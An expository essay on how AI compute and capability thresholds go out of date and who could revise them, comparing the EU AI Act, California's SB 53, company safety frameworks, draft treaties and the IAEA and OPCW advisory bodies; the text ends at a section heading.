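# Scientific advisory panels as proposers of revisions to AI thresholds

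## AI thresholds and why they go out of date

In AI regulation, a threshold is the level above which a rule or agreement applies to a system or activity. Most AI models pose little danger, but a few might pose a great deal, and a threshold limits a rule to those few. Some thresholds, called compute thresholds, are amounts of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Others, called capability thresholds, are things a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Tests are needed to determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

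Both kinds of threshold go out of date faster than legislatures usually act, so someone has to keep proposing revisions. One candidate is an international scientific panel, a group of experts that advises many governments at once. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this for climate, and the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does it for chemical weapons. AI now has the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report. Whether any such body could propose a revision depends on its mandate, its access to facts that developers hold, and which parts of a threshold go out of date and how fast.

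### Why regulators count operations

Training a modern AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers by multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition of two numbers is one operation (a "floating-point operation" when the numbers have decimal places), and training compute is the total number of operations used in training. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second reach a total of 10^25 in about 29 days. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second.

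Compute serves as a proxy for capability, which is what matters but is harder to measure. Developers raise capability by training larger models on more data, which takes more compute. They can also raise it with more efficient algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes, and these algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability.

The main advantage of compute as a proxy is that it can be estimated before training starts, from the developer's plan and the number of chips. A capability test needs a model that is at least partly trained. A compute threshold therefore lets a government call for an audit before the training run, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of an international power to pause AI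 development, similarly defends compute as an indirect but objective measure that allows action before dangerous abilities emerge. But the computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), considers the relation between compute and risk so uncertain and changeable that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted".

### The lines now in force

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to that class if it has "high impact capabilities". The legal test is therefore ultimately one of capability, but the Act presumes that a model meets it if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. This year's amendments left that threshold unchanged. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, includes the threshold and gives the European Commission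 the power to change it. The Commission says the figure is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far, and estimates that training at that scale costs an eight-figure sum.

California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than that, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The heavier duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an archive copy of the full text.

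One of those duties is to publish a safety framework that defines the developer's own capability thresholds. The law thus demands that such thresholds exist and leaves their content to the companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, has four:

- help that lets people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential;
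- the ability to replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of that kind;
- enough access, trust and autonomy that sabotage by the AI system itself could plausibly lead to catastrophe;
- the automation, or dramatic acceleration, of research in key fields, for now chiefly AI research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It recognises two levels, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines: a model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the "Critical" level could open new ones. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit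 them without a person guiding each step. The definitions of these levels may not last long. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new framework was on the way, though OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still uses the High and Critical levels.

As of December 2026, no international agreement sets a binding AI threshold. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an agreement on AI security despite American resistance, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Finland and Norway lead a proposal, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. In late November, Brussels still saw a global deal only as a prospect after the US midterm elections, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

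An agreement among states to forgo "frontier AI", the most advanced models of the moment, would need a threshold that its parties could revise, because the models it covered would change every year. By contrast, most states forgo a fairly stable object under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear explosive device, and whatever that ban covered in 1968 it still covers today.

### How a compute threshold decays

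Suppose that a given capability costs C operations of training compute today. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a developer needs to reach that capability, improves by a factor g each year. After t years the same capability costs

C / g^t

operations. The number in the statute stays put while the capability that legislators had in mind slips below it.

Estimating g is hard because methods and compute have improved together, and one has to separate what each contributed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). They then assumed that

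capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is the return on compute and b the quality of the methods. Within a family of models that share one training recipe, b stays the same, so the differences in size reveal k. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Required compute therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

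At that rate, a capability that requires 10^25 operations today will require about 1.7 × 10^24 in a year and 2.8 × 10^23 in two. The requirement falls tenfold in about fifteen months. A developer could then use 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, to match a model that today only just reaches California's threshold of 10^26. A regulator who wanted to keep covering the same capability would have to halve the threshold every four to five months.

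But six is the middle of a very wide range. The separate estimates for the LLaMA families are 5, 4 and 20, and their confidence intervals together run from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The estimate of 20 comes from LLaMA 3.1, where k is much lower than in the older families. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trust that result less, but found no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got a factor of 9, with a range from 3 to 40. They also assumed that compute savings come equally fast at every scale. The rate might be higher at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, but they lacked the data to check. This is a problem for anyone setting thresholds, because the legal thresholds are at the top of the scale.

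Other published figures differ as much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on an earlier estimate of about 3 per year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from 3 to 60. The table applies some of these factors to a capability that requires 10^25 operations today.

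| Yearly factor g | Origin of the estimate | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Earlier estimate, used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 60 | Highest estimate in *The Closing Window* | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

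Because the formula raises g to a power, uncertainty about g compounds over time. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 20 after one year and 400 after two. This is a reason to measure again at short intervals rather than write a schedule of future cuts into an agreement.

The rate can change. Researchers need compute to develop and test new methods, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* raises the possibility that an agreement restricting compute would therefore also slow the decay of its own threshold. However, if AI systems take over much of the research, g could rise well above its past values. Lowering the threshold also works only for so long. As *The Closing Window* points out, dangerous training runs would eventually fit on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors, and if one consumer graphics chip were enough, governing AI through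 compute would probably be infeasible.

### Computation that the thresholds miss

The formula describes only training, but developers can also make a model more capable by using more computation when it runs, known as inference. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers from which a program keeps the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that such techniques can change a model's risk dramatically without any additional training. Neither the European nor the Californian threshold counts inference computation.

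Training that builds on existing models causes a related difficulty. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets comparable ability with much less compute, perhaps too little to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. California counts this compute toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, but it makes little difference. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would still be below the threshold after adding 1%, regardless of what it learned from fine-tuning.

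If regulators set a threshold for inference too, it would go out of date in the same way, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), because better algorithms also reduce the computation a highly capable system needs in use.

### How capability thresholds age

A capability threshold does not go out of date when training takes less compute. A model that can guide a science graduate through making a catastrophic weapon is equally dangerous whether it took 10^26 operations to train or 10^23. To keep the baseline from drifting in its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic compares the model's help with what a team could do in a world with only the AI models of 2023.

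The tests used to check AI thresholds become less informative as models improve. In the statistical framework of Ho and colleagues, an AI model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the curve flattens towards 100% as capability grows. On the flat part, a large gain in capability barely changes the score, so the test no longer separates a strong model from a much stronger one. Most benchmarks saturate in this way within years or even months. A developer can then no longer cite a low score as evidence that a model falls short of a threshold, and has to make the case by other means. When Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked.

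The wording of thresholds also goes out of date. Anthropic's changelog shows that the company stopped fixing its tests in advance in October 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It reworded the threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, commenting that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also rewrote the threshold for new weapons in May. The research threshold is now met if models could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

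The word "expects" has already affected how a company applied this threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with the company's report from the day before on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. But an outside panel cannot rerun a company's forecast about models that do not yet exist, as it could a test.

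### Up as well as down

Every part of the decay formula implies a lower threshold over time, which is the right direction if the threshold is meant to catch a fixed level of danger. California's legislators anticipated this in the findings at the start of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

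The same statute also contains a reason to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Its drafters wanted to follow the frontier and spare smaller companies behind it, and they provided for a yearly review of whether the definition of "frontier model" still fits models at the frontier. The European Commission likewise ties its class of systemic-risk models to the most advanced models at a given time, and accepts that the class may change as society adapts to more capable systems. A model that alarmed people when it was new may be commonplace three years later, with defences in place against its misuse. A threshold that still covered it would then burden many ordinary developers for little benefit.

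Capability thresholds have also moved up. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 the company made that ability a checkpoint for further testing instead, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it had first specified, did not warrant those safeguards.

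## What a panel can settle about a threshold and what it cannot

When Anthropic turned its threshold for self-copying models into a checkpoint, it weighed the evidence, wrote the new text and put it into force itself. Under public rules, several bodies usually share this work, and an expert panel may do any part of it. A body assesses when it summarises evidence, alerts when it warns of a particular case, recommends when it advises a change, proposes when it formally submits a text for decision, and adopts when it makes a text binding. One can identify a body's actual role by asking what would happen if it did its part and nobody else acted.

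| Role | What the body does | What follows if nobody else acts |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Summarises evidence about models, compute or tests | Nothing, and nobody owes the body an answer |
| Alert | Warns an authority about a particular model | The authority has an open case that it should have answered |
| Recommend | Advises a change to the threshold | The advice never reaches a vote |
| Propose | Puts a new threshold before those who decide | The text awaits a decision, and the old threshold stays in force |
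| Adopt | Makes a new threshold binding | The new threshold applies |

A panel with the right to propose can formally introduce a text itself, whereas one that can only recommend needs a sponsor with that right. A role lower in the table does not always carry more power than the one above it. For example, an alert concerns a single model and leaves the threshold unchanged, but it can oblige an official to respond. The same official may be free to ignore advice to rewrite the whole rule.

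### Who may change the European and Californian thresholds

In the European Union, the Commission adopts changes to the AI Act's thresholds by delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without a new vote of the legislature. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" so that they "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons.

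The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the checks. Before it adopts a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts designated by the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Parliament or the Council can also take the whole power away from the Commission at any time.

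The EU's scientific panel has a weaker role. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They advise the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, on how to test and classify those models. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, they may also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class.

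Panel members can start work on an alert without waiting for a request. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) then requires a simple majority of the panel to approve it. Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or take other measures. If it decides against all of these, it closes the alert. The panel can therefore require the AI Office to make a decision but cannot dictate what it decides.

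Alerts can still deal with dangerous models that an outdated threshold misses, one at a time. The Commission may place a model in the systemic-risk class after an alert even if its training took less than 10^25 operations. Alerts do not help a harmless model that the threshold catches, and they do not change the threshold. Article 51(3) gives the panel no part in changing it. The experts the Commission must consult under Article 97 are the member states' own, though it may also ask the panel for advice.

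California's arrangement stops at recommending. Every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must tell the Legislature whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers need changing, and if so how. If the Legislature ignores the report, 10^26 stays. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department has to take into account:

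- comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the rule will apply to them;
- how simple that is to determine;
- whether outsiders can verify it.

These are sensible criteria for a workable definition, but they don't cover how many dangerous models the state should tolerate below the threshold to spare harmless ones.

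California legislators considered giving state officials the power to adopt revisions, not just recommend them. An earlier text of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, lists the removal of this power among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The law that passed requires yearly recommendations instead. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the bill's definition each year by regulation, as LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* records.

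### Draft treaties with a body that revises the limits

Two draft treaties would go further and give a technical body power over the thresholds. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on AI systems above 10^24 operations and regulation of those above 10^21. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold. Article VI also has them negotiate the creation of an international agency that "would be responsible for adjusting" both thresholds. The agency could also clear the way to lifting the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The article attaches no vote or veto to the power to adjust thresholds. As worded, it lets the agency adopt changes itself, which is hard to reconcile with the states' yearly review.

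The more detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a full draft treaty for this halt. It forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect training runs and keep the definitions up to date.

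In ordinary cases the technical body proposes changes through its Director-General, and either council member can veto them. The draft is less clear about what happens if both members stay silent, because one clause lets the technical body modify the thresholds and another requires consensus for any "proactive" council decision.

In urgent cases, where inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so the technical body can adopt a temporary change but only propose a lasting one. Because the power applies only when inaction is dangerous, it would almost always be used to tighten limits rather than relax them.

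The council also keeps control through the Director-General, whom it appoints for four years and can recall. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which describes the agreement as of May, says the council still acts only by unanimous consensus. Scher and colleagues wanted few parties to have a say over changes so that the agreement could respond quickly. The drawback is that one government can undo any emergency change by waiting a month.

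Some designers doubt that states would hand over even this much. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scheme in which chips would have built-in mechanisms to enforce agreed rules, and clusters of chips without these mechanisms would be limited in size. A coordinating body would follow the state of the art, but countries would have to renegotiate the limit continuously. A state that makes its own chips could leave the mechanisms out, and nothing could physically stop it, so a limit it rejected would have little force, no matter who had adopted it.

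### Speed is a reason to delegate

The argument for these designs is that technical experts should propose changes to thresholds because thresholds become outdated faster than states amend treaties, and because whether a threshold is outdated is a technical question.

The first premise is largely right. LawAI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), a response to California's draft report on frontier AI, singled out numerical thresholds as especially likely to become obsolete. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would revise compute thresholds as often as "every couple of months". Treaty amendments usually need ratification by a large share of the parties, which can take years. The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, agreed in December 2012, set emission limits for 2013 to 2020 but entered into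 force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the slowest of the estimates in common use, it falls by a factor of about 6,600 in eight years.

But the delay comes from ratification, and governments can avoid ratification without involving scientists. The Commission's delegated acts need three to six months after adoption. If the compute required for a given capability falls sixfold each year, which is the central estimate, it drops by about a third in three months and by more than half in six. That lag is tolerable. A fast procedure may still go unused, though, as the Commission has held its power since August 2024 and the threshold is still 10^25.

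A fixed timetable would also miss sudden jumps in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture used in today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The thirty-day emergency power makes sense given such jumps. They would also ban research into more efficient methods so that thresholds go out of date more slowly. This would make revisions less urgent, but it would hold back science, which they say is normally a bad idea.

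### What the evidence leaves open

The problem with the argument is its second premise. A threshold becomes outdated relative to a purpose, and lawmakers set that purpose. A panel that does not know whether they want the threshold to track the most advanced models or to catch a fixed level of danger cannot tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

Suppose, then, that lawmakers have made the purpose clear: to catch dangerous models. Take an invented case in which a panel has tested every model and knows which are dangerous. A threshold at 10^25 operations misses 2 dangerous models and catches 1 harmless one. A threshold at 10^24 misses none and catches 8 harmless ones. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous model and F the cost of a false alarm, meaning a harmless model that the rule covers. The higher threshold costs 2M + F, and the lower one costs 8F. The lower threshold is better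 only if

2M + F > 8F, that is, M > 3.5F.

The panel can supply all four counts, and anyone can derive the 3.5 from them. But no test of a model can show whether a miss is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That depends on how people weigh lives at risk against delayed products, the expense of audits and research that never happens. Governments have to make that choice, and they may well want different thresholds even if they accept every number in the panel's report. A country that hosts AI developers bears most of the harm from false alarms, while an epidemic that began with the help of a missed model would spread beyond that country's borders.

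The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the rule requires. In California, a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million mainly has to publish a short report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. MIRI's draft bans training any model above the upper threshold unless the technical body makes an exception for an activity it considers safe, such as medical technology. The same evidence can therefore support a low threshold for monitoring and a much higher one for a ban, and a panel has to know which it is working on.

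Scher and colleagues say openly why they chose a low threshold. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that the harm from a threshold set too high would be massive. Their threshold would forbid new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and that anyone can already download. For people who fear human extinction, M is so much larger than F that false alarms hardly count. This position is coherent, but it depends on a view about extinction and on what Scher and colleagues would give up to avoid it, neither of which can be derived from data on compute.

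Other designers have chosen different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which include figures. These four would forbid training above compute limits that range from 10^24, in MIRI's draft, through 10^25 to 10^27. Different dates and purposes probably explain some of this thousandfold spread, but all four sets of designers could draw on much the same public evidence.

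Even the panel's counts are less purely technical than they appear in the invented case. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer hard questions about biology and still be unable to guide an amateur in making a weapon. So whoever chooses the test and its pass mark affects how many models count as dangerous, and whether the higher threshold "misses" one of them or four. The break-even ratio in the example is 7 with one miss and 1.75 with four.

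### The honest broker and its critics

Philosophers of science had this dispute long before AI. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, since they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Heather Douglas countered in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that values enter earlier, when researchers classify ambiguous results. In a dioxin study she used as an example, pathologists looking at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed cancer. A panel that grades AI models on a biology test faces the same kind of decision.

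The first objection to having experts propose thresholds is that a panel that names one figure may present a value judgement as a finding. Politicians can have reasons to let this happen. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) how American agencies presented their choices about chemical limits as if they followed from the science alone, partly because courts and the public were less likely to challenge science.

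Critics also object to false precision. Estimates of the yearly fall in required compute range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60, and a proposal of, say, 2 × 10^24 doesn't show that range. A law needs a single figure, as a speed limit does, and picking one from within a range is fine unless readers mistake it for a measurement. Scher and colleagues guard against this by calling their numbers best guesses that need further study.

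The last worry is that proposing a threshold gives developers and states that dislike it a reason to attack the panel's members or to get their own people appointed. They may also begin to distrust the panel's summaries of evidence. A panel that only assesses evidence faces less of this risk. This is probably the most serious of the three objections for an international body, because it depends on states for its members and its mandate.

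Replies usually start from *The Honest Broker* (2007), in which the political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for scientists. A pure scientist publishes findings without regard to their use, and a science arbiter answers factual questions from officials. An issue advocate argues for one course of action, while an honest broker lays out several and explains the consequences of each. Pielke accepted open advocacy but criticised stealth advocacy, in which experts push for one outcome while claiming only to report the science. He thought that groups with diverse views made better honest brokers than individuals, which counts in favour of panels.

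Pielke also distinguished disputes that better information can settle from disputes over values. People in the path of a tornado all want to survive, so better information about its course settles what they should do. People who disagree about abortion want different things, and more data will not reconcile them. Disputes over AI thresholds are partly of each kind. Nobody wants a catastrophe, and better tests would narrow many disagreements, but people differ on how much progress they would give up for a small reduction in risk.

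An honest broker would give governments several thresholds with the consequences of each. In the invented case, a third threshold at 3 × 10^24 might miss 1 dangerous model and catch 3 harmless ones, for a total loss of M + 3F. It is the best choice for any government that considers a miss between 2 and 5 times as bad as a false alarm. Below 2, the threshold at 10^25 is best, and above 5, the one at 10^24 is. A government that considers a miss 4 times as bad would have picked 10^24 from the original pair but now prefers the middle option. So a panel can steer the outcome by leaving options off its list, even if every figure it gives is correct. It can reduce this influence, but not remove it, by publishing results for a whole range of thresholds.

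Alternatively, governments could fix the acceptable risk first and let the panel work out the matching threshold. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal along these lines by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop those above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung similarly advised companies in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) to decide how much risk is too much, then use that decision to help set capability thresholds.

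California's legislators have done part of this. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so scientists know which harms to look for. But the law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and doesn't specify a probability. Politicians rarely volunteer one, because a government that announced it would accept a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of such an incident would have to defend that number if one happened.

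If governments agreed on a ratio of M to F, the case for an expert proposer would be much stronger. A panel could put a single figure to a vote, show how it follows from the agreed ratio and the latest counts, and repeat this every few months. Without an agreed ratio, a panel can still propose a figure if it states how it weighed M against F and lets governments substitute their own weighting.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

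The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that states do not divert material to weapons. It plans inspections around a technical threshold for missing material, the "significant quantity", which has not changed for decades. This is roughly the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity of either material, if unirradiated, within about a month.

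The figures date from the 1970s and come from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a group of experts who advise the agency's Director General. Critics have long considered them too high. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could get an explosion equal to a thousand tonnes of TNT from about 1 kg. They wanted the agency to cut its figures to roughly an eighth.

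The IAEA says that the figures allow for material lost during conversion and manufacture and are not meant as the minimum for a bomb. This answers part of the criticism, but it does less to address the point about skilled designers and leaves out the cost of a lower figure. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. If a significant quantity were 1 kg, the uncertainty would be eighty of them, and the plant would look far harder to safeguard although nothing in it had changed. Inspectors would need to visit more often, at member states' expense. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much these costs, rather than the physics of bombs, have kept the figures in place.

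Leaving the plutonium figure unchanged does limited harm, because a given bomb design needs the same amount of plutonium today as it did in 1945. A compute threshold is not based on a fixed quantity like this.

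## The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board and the list of controlled chemicals

Chemical weapons resemble AI models more closely than plutonium does, because chemists can keep making new ones. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by combining a general ban with three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which states can revise. The OPCW, which carries out the Convention from The Hague, has also had a standing panel of scientists since 1998. The schedules did not change from April 1997, when the Convention entered into force, until June 2020, even though the OPCW should be at least as well placed as any other treaty body to turn scientific advice into an up-to-date list. The panel had no right to propose the text of the 2020 changes.

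### Whom the Board advises

Article VIII, paragraph 21(h), of the Convention provides for the Scientific Advisory Board. Under this paragraph, the Conference of the States Parties (the yearly meeting of all member states) directs the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, to set up a board of experts. The Board advises the Director-General, who in turn gives specialised advice to the Conference, to individual states, or to the Executive Council, a group of 41 states that oversees the OPCW's work between conferences.

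The Board has 25 members. OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004), the decision that contains the Board's terms of reference, requires the Director-General to choose them from experts nominated by states, cover the relevant sciences and distribute the seats fairly among regions. Members come from universities, research institutes, chemical companies and defence organisations. They serve as individuals rather than delegates, for at most two consecutive three-year terms. The OPCW's regular budget covers travel to one meeting a year. Further meetings depend on other funding, and the European Union has paid for several of the working groups.

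These temporary working groups work on narrower questions, each with a deadline. The Director-General sets them up, a Board member chairs each one, and they can include outside specialists. The Board reviews a group's report and may comment on it, but must attach it unaltered to its own report.

The Director-General has a good deal of control over the Board's work. Under the rules of procedure in OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), he can put items on the Board's agenda and dismiss a member for just cause, and he decides whether observers may attend. Members must go through his staff to communicate formally with states. The Board meets in closed session and adopts its reports by consensus, recording minority views where members cannot agree on a conclusion. The Director-General then submits the reports to the Executive Council with his own response, as Tang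 (2018), then the Board's vice-chair, explained in *Overview of the SAB's Report to the 4th Review Conference*. The terms of reference do not oblige the Council to act on the reports.

Two of the Board's tasks directly concern the schedules. It reports on scientific developments and, "as necessary", advises on schedule changes "originated by States Parties". It can therefore assess and recommend, but its terms of reference imply that any proposal comes from a state.

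### Kilograms and percentages

India's authority for the Convention, NACWC, says the choice of scheduled chemicals took into account their toxicity, any past use in war, and their commercial usefulness. Schedule 1 lists nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedules 2 and 3 list chemicals with more legitimate uses, including precursors, which could be used to make weapons.

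Much of industry handles such chemicals, so the Convention's Verification Annex adds numerical thresholds. A plant must be declared if it handles more than a set quantity in a year, and it is subject to routine inspection above a second, higher quantity.

| Chemicals | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2 | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
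| Precursors in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Like compute for AI, quantity is a proxy here for how much harm someone could do with the chemical.

Many products contain a little of a scheduled chemical, and declaring them all would be pointless. The Verification Annex requires a declaration for such a mixture only if the ease of recovering the chemical, together with its total weight, poses a risk to the Convention's purpose. The negotiators left it to the Conference to turn this test into a percentage. Until it did, states applied their own limits, so a plant in one country might have to declare a mixture that a competitor in a neighbouring country did not.

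In May 2000, the Conference set a concentration limit of 30% for Schedule 3 chemicals and the precursors in Schedule 2. It did not agree on limits for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 until December 2009, more than twelve years after the Convention entered into force. States do not have to declare mixtures with 1% or less of such a chemical. Between 1% and 10%, they have to declare only if the yearly amount of the chemical reaches the inspection threshold. For example, a plant that makes 5 tonnes a year of a mixture containing 5% PFIB, a poisonous gas formed as a by-product of making some plastics, produces 250 kg of PFIB. That is above the ordinary declaration threshold of 100 kg, but the plant is exempt because it stays below the inspection threshold of 1 tonne. If it made 40 tonnes of the same mixture, it would have 2 tonnes of PFIB to declare.

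*The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* (2024), a blog article, lists the 2009 limits among the decisions that drew on the Board's advice. Chemists can judge how hard it is to extract PFIB from a mixture, but states had to negotiate how much risk justifies the paperwork. The article also notes that once the Board has given its advice, further progress depends on the OPCW and its members.

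Progress has been uneven. The Board advised the Convention's 2018 review conference on Schedule 3 chemicals that industry makes in large volumes. By June 2019 nobody had discussed a proposal in response, according to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019). States had been discussing the recommendations of two earlier working groups since 2015, including how to declare complex mixtures, but had not yet agreed on some of them.

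The Board's task has been easier when it was asked how to interpret an existing entry. In 2016 the Director-General asked about molecules that differ from a listed chemical only in their isotopes or in the spatial arrangement of their atoms. The Board advised treating them as listed too. Such advice can close a gap without an amendment if states accept the interpretation.

### How a state gets a chemical onto the list

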